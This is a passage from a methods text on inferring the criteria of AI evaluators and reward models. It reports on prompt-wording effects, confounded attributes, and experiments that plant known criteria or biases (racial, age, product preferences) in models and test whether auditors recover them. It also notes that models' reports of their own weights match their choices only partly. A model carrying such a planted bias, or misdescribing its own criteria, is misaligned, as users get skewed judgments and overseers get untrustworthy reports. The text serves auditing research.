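The wording of the prompt also affects the results. In a task about whether a person or an AI had written a text, Laubrock measured how post-training changed models' sensitivity in 18 combinations of model and collection. The average size of the change was 0.43, but putting the question before the text instead of after it altered the measured change by an average of 0.30. Average sensitivity across models still fell after post-training, but it fell with all three versions of the prompt in only 8 of the 18 combinations. An analyst should therefore attribute criteria to an evaluator with particular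 instructions, and test several wordings before attributing them to the model in general.

### Two names for one attribute

Even if length and correctness always occur together in a collection, someone can separate them by writing a long wrong answer. But if conciseness is defined as having few words, "penalises length" and "rewards conciseness" describe the same behavior, so no text can distinguish them.

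The problem is harder to notice with three attributes. Define density as the number of facts per word. For every answer with at least one fact:

log(facts) = log(words) + log(density)

If an evaluator's score equals log(facts), one analyst can say that it rewards the number of facts, and another that it rewards length and density equally. Both descriptions predict the correct score for every text, because any two of these quantities determine the third. The first description is simpler, which is a reason to prefer it as a summary but isn't evidence about how the evaluator calculates its score.

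As with detail and length, the analyst should state what is held fixed. Here, longer answers score higher when the density of facts is fixed, but not when the number of facts is fixed.

### Predicting cases on which rivals disagree

When two descriptions of an evaluator's criteria predict different scores for some texts, the best test is to compare their predictions with the evaluator's actual scores on those texts. Suppose a judge picks the more detailed of two answers 90% of the time, regardless of length, and that the longer answer is the more detailed one in 950 of 1,000 ordinary pairs.

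| Prediction | Correct in all 1,000 pairs | Correct in the 50 pairs where they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The judge picks the more detailed answer | 90% | 90% |
| The judge picks the longer answer | 86% | 10% |

Both predictions look accurate overall, and the small difference in their overall accuracy hides a decisive difference on the 50 informative pairs. The analyst should settle both predictions before collecting the judge's choices. If both predictions do badly, the judge probably responds to something else. Evaluators such as D and E agree on every text, so informative cases have to come from new instructions or additional information.

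Testing fresh cases can also correct a researcher's own earlier finding. In a pilot with 50 worlds, Zhang and colleagues saw a large interaction between the quality of the evidence and the independence of the sources. They specified a test for it in advance and ran it on the main set of worlds with six Qwen models. None of the five models with enough valid answers showed a statistically significant interaction, and including interactions hardly improved predictions of held-out choices.

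The new texts should include the kind the evaluator will encounter in use. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed test collection cannot show whether a correction to a reward model has removed a bias, shifted it to another attribute or gone too far. The difference may appear only in the answers of a chatbot trained with the corrected reward. They recommend measuring several attributes in those answers as well as in the original collection.

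Retraining an evaluator to remove a suspected bias gives weaker evidence about the cause. A study by He and colleagues collected six suspected biases from one reward model's scores on 50 pairs of answers, then used such findings to create training data. All three retrained reward models did better on two tests of bias. The suspected biases were therefore useful for retraining, but the training data could also have made the models less sensitive to other attributes that accompany the named ones.

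### Recovering planted criteria

Analysts rarely know an evaluator's true criteria, so they can't check directly whether a method finds them. One solution is to train a model to use known criteria, then test whether the method recovers them.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between options of one kind, such as apartments or refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and each character gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to 100. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then had the models make 50 new choices per character and fitted a logistic regression to them.

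| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Planted weights and weights estimated from choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Estimated weights and weights the model reported | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Measured by correlation, regression recovered the planted weights well, and better than the models' own reports matched the weights they used. The estimated weights may differ from the planted ones because 50 choices did not allow perfect estimation or because the models did not learn the weights exactly. The task was also easier than analysing a judge of ordinary text, because each option was described by the same five attributes and nobody had to work out how detailed or polite a passage was.

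Training a model to judge ordinary text by one criterion can teach it a different one. Laubrock added 1,994 correctly labeled judgments to a model's training data, each on whether a person or an AI had written a German news text. The trained model became better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but it ranked only about 34% of pairs of short chat messages correctly, even though a probe on its internal state could rank about 82% correctly. The features that indicated AI writing in the news texts tended to indicate human writing in the chats.

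Laubrock tested this explanation by predicting the model's score for each chat message. A probe trained on news articles, using the model's state before this training, gave scores that correlated at 0.68 with the trained model's. For models trained on random labels, the correlation was 0.04. A classifier based only on the words in the same articles gave scores that correlated at 0.32 with the trained model's, but this fell to 0.06 after accounting for the probe. The model had therefore learned to use features it already represented, which indicated AI authorship in only one kind of text.

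Another version of the experiment used labels based on how formal a text was. After training, Laubrock noticed that these labels also correlated with the text's length, its topic and the model that had written it. Successful training on such labels would not show that the trained model had learned formality, so planted criteria can be confounded in the same way as natural ones.

Finding that something is wrong is easier than identifying the attribute responsible. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models with planted biases related to patients' race, gender or age. An automated language-model auditor tried to discover each bias, and another model graded its report from 1 to 5. Racial bias was the easiest to find and age bias the hardest. For one model with an age bias, the auditor scored between 3.00 and 3.33 when it could only ask questions, because it noticed that the model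 chose the most aggressive treatment. When it could also alter the model's internal state, it pursued a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium, never tested the patient's age and scored 1.00 every time. For racial bias, access to the internal state helped on average.

The name given to a discovered feature also matters when researchers plant attributes in texts instead of in an evaluator. In a test with cover letters, Arnaudo and colleagues recorded separately whether a feature tracked a planted attribute and whether its name matched that attribute. A feature that closely tracked correctness but was named "thoroughness" would pass only the first check.

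Recovery tests should also count criteria that a method reports but nobody planted. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes audits of models with a planted preference, for owls in one case and Fanta in another. In roughly 25% of sessions, the auditor reported a bias toward nuclear energy, which the researchers had not planted. In about 60% of those sessions, it reported nothing else. The paper recommends counting how often independent sessions find the same preference, since a single report is unreliable. But the nuclear energy bias was itself reported repeatedly, so repetition alone does not show that a report is correct. The model may also have had that tendency before the researchers planted anything. Auditing the original model the same way would show whether the reported bias came from the planting.

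None of these studies tested the case of D and E by training one evaluator to reward length and another to reward detail inferred from length. To do so, researchers would have to confirm that the second evaluator's score follows its estimate of detail, for example by improving that estimate and checking whether the score changes. Writing the criterion into the prompt would be easier than training, but it may not work. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, an explicit rule for weighing evidence worked only partly in two models and hardly at all in the third.
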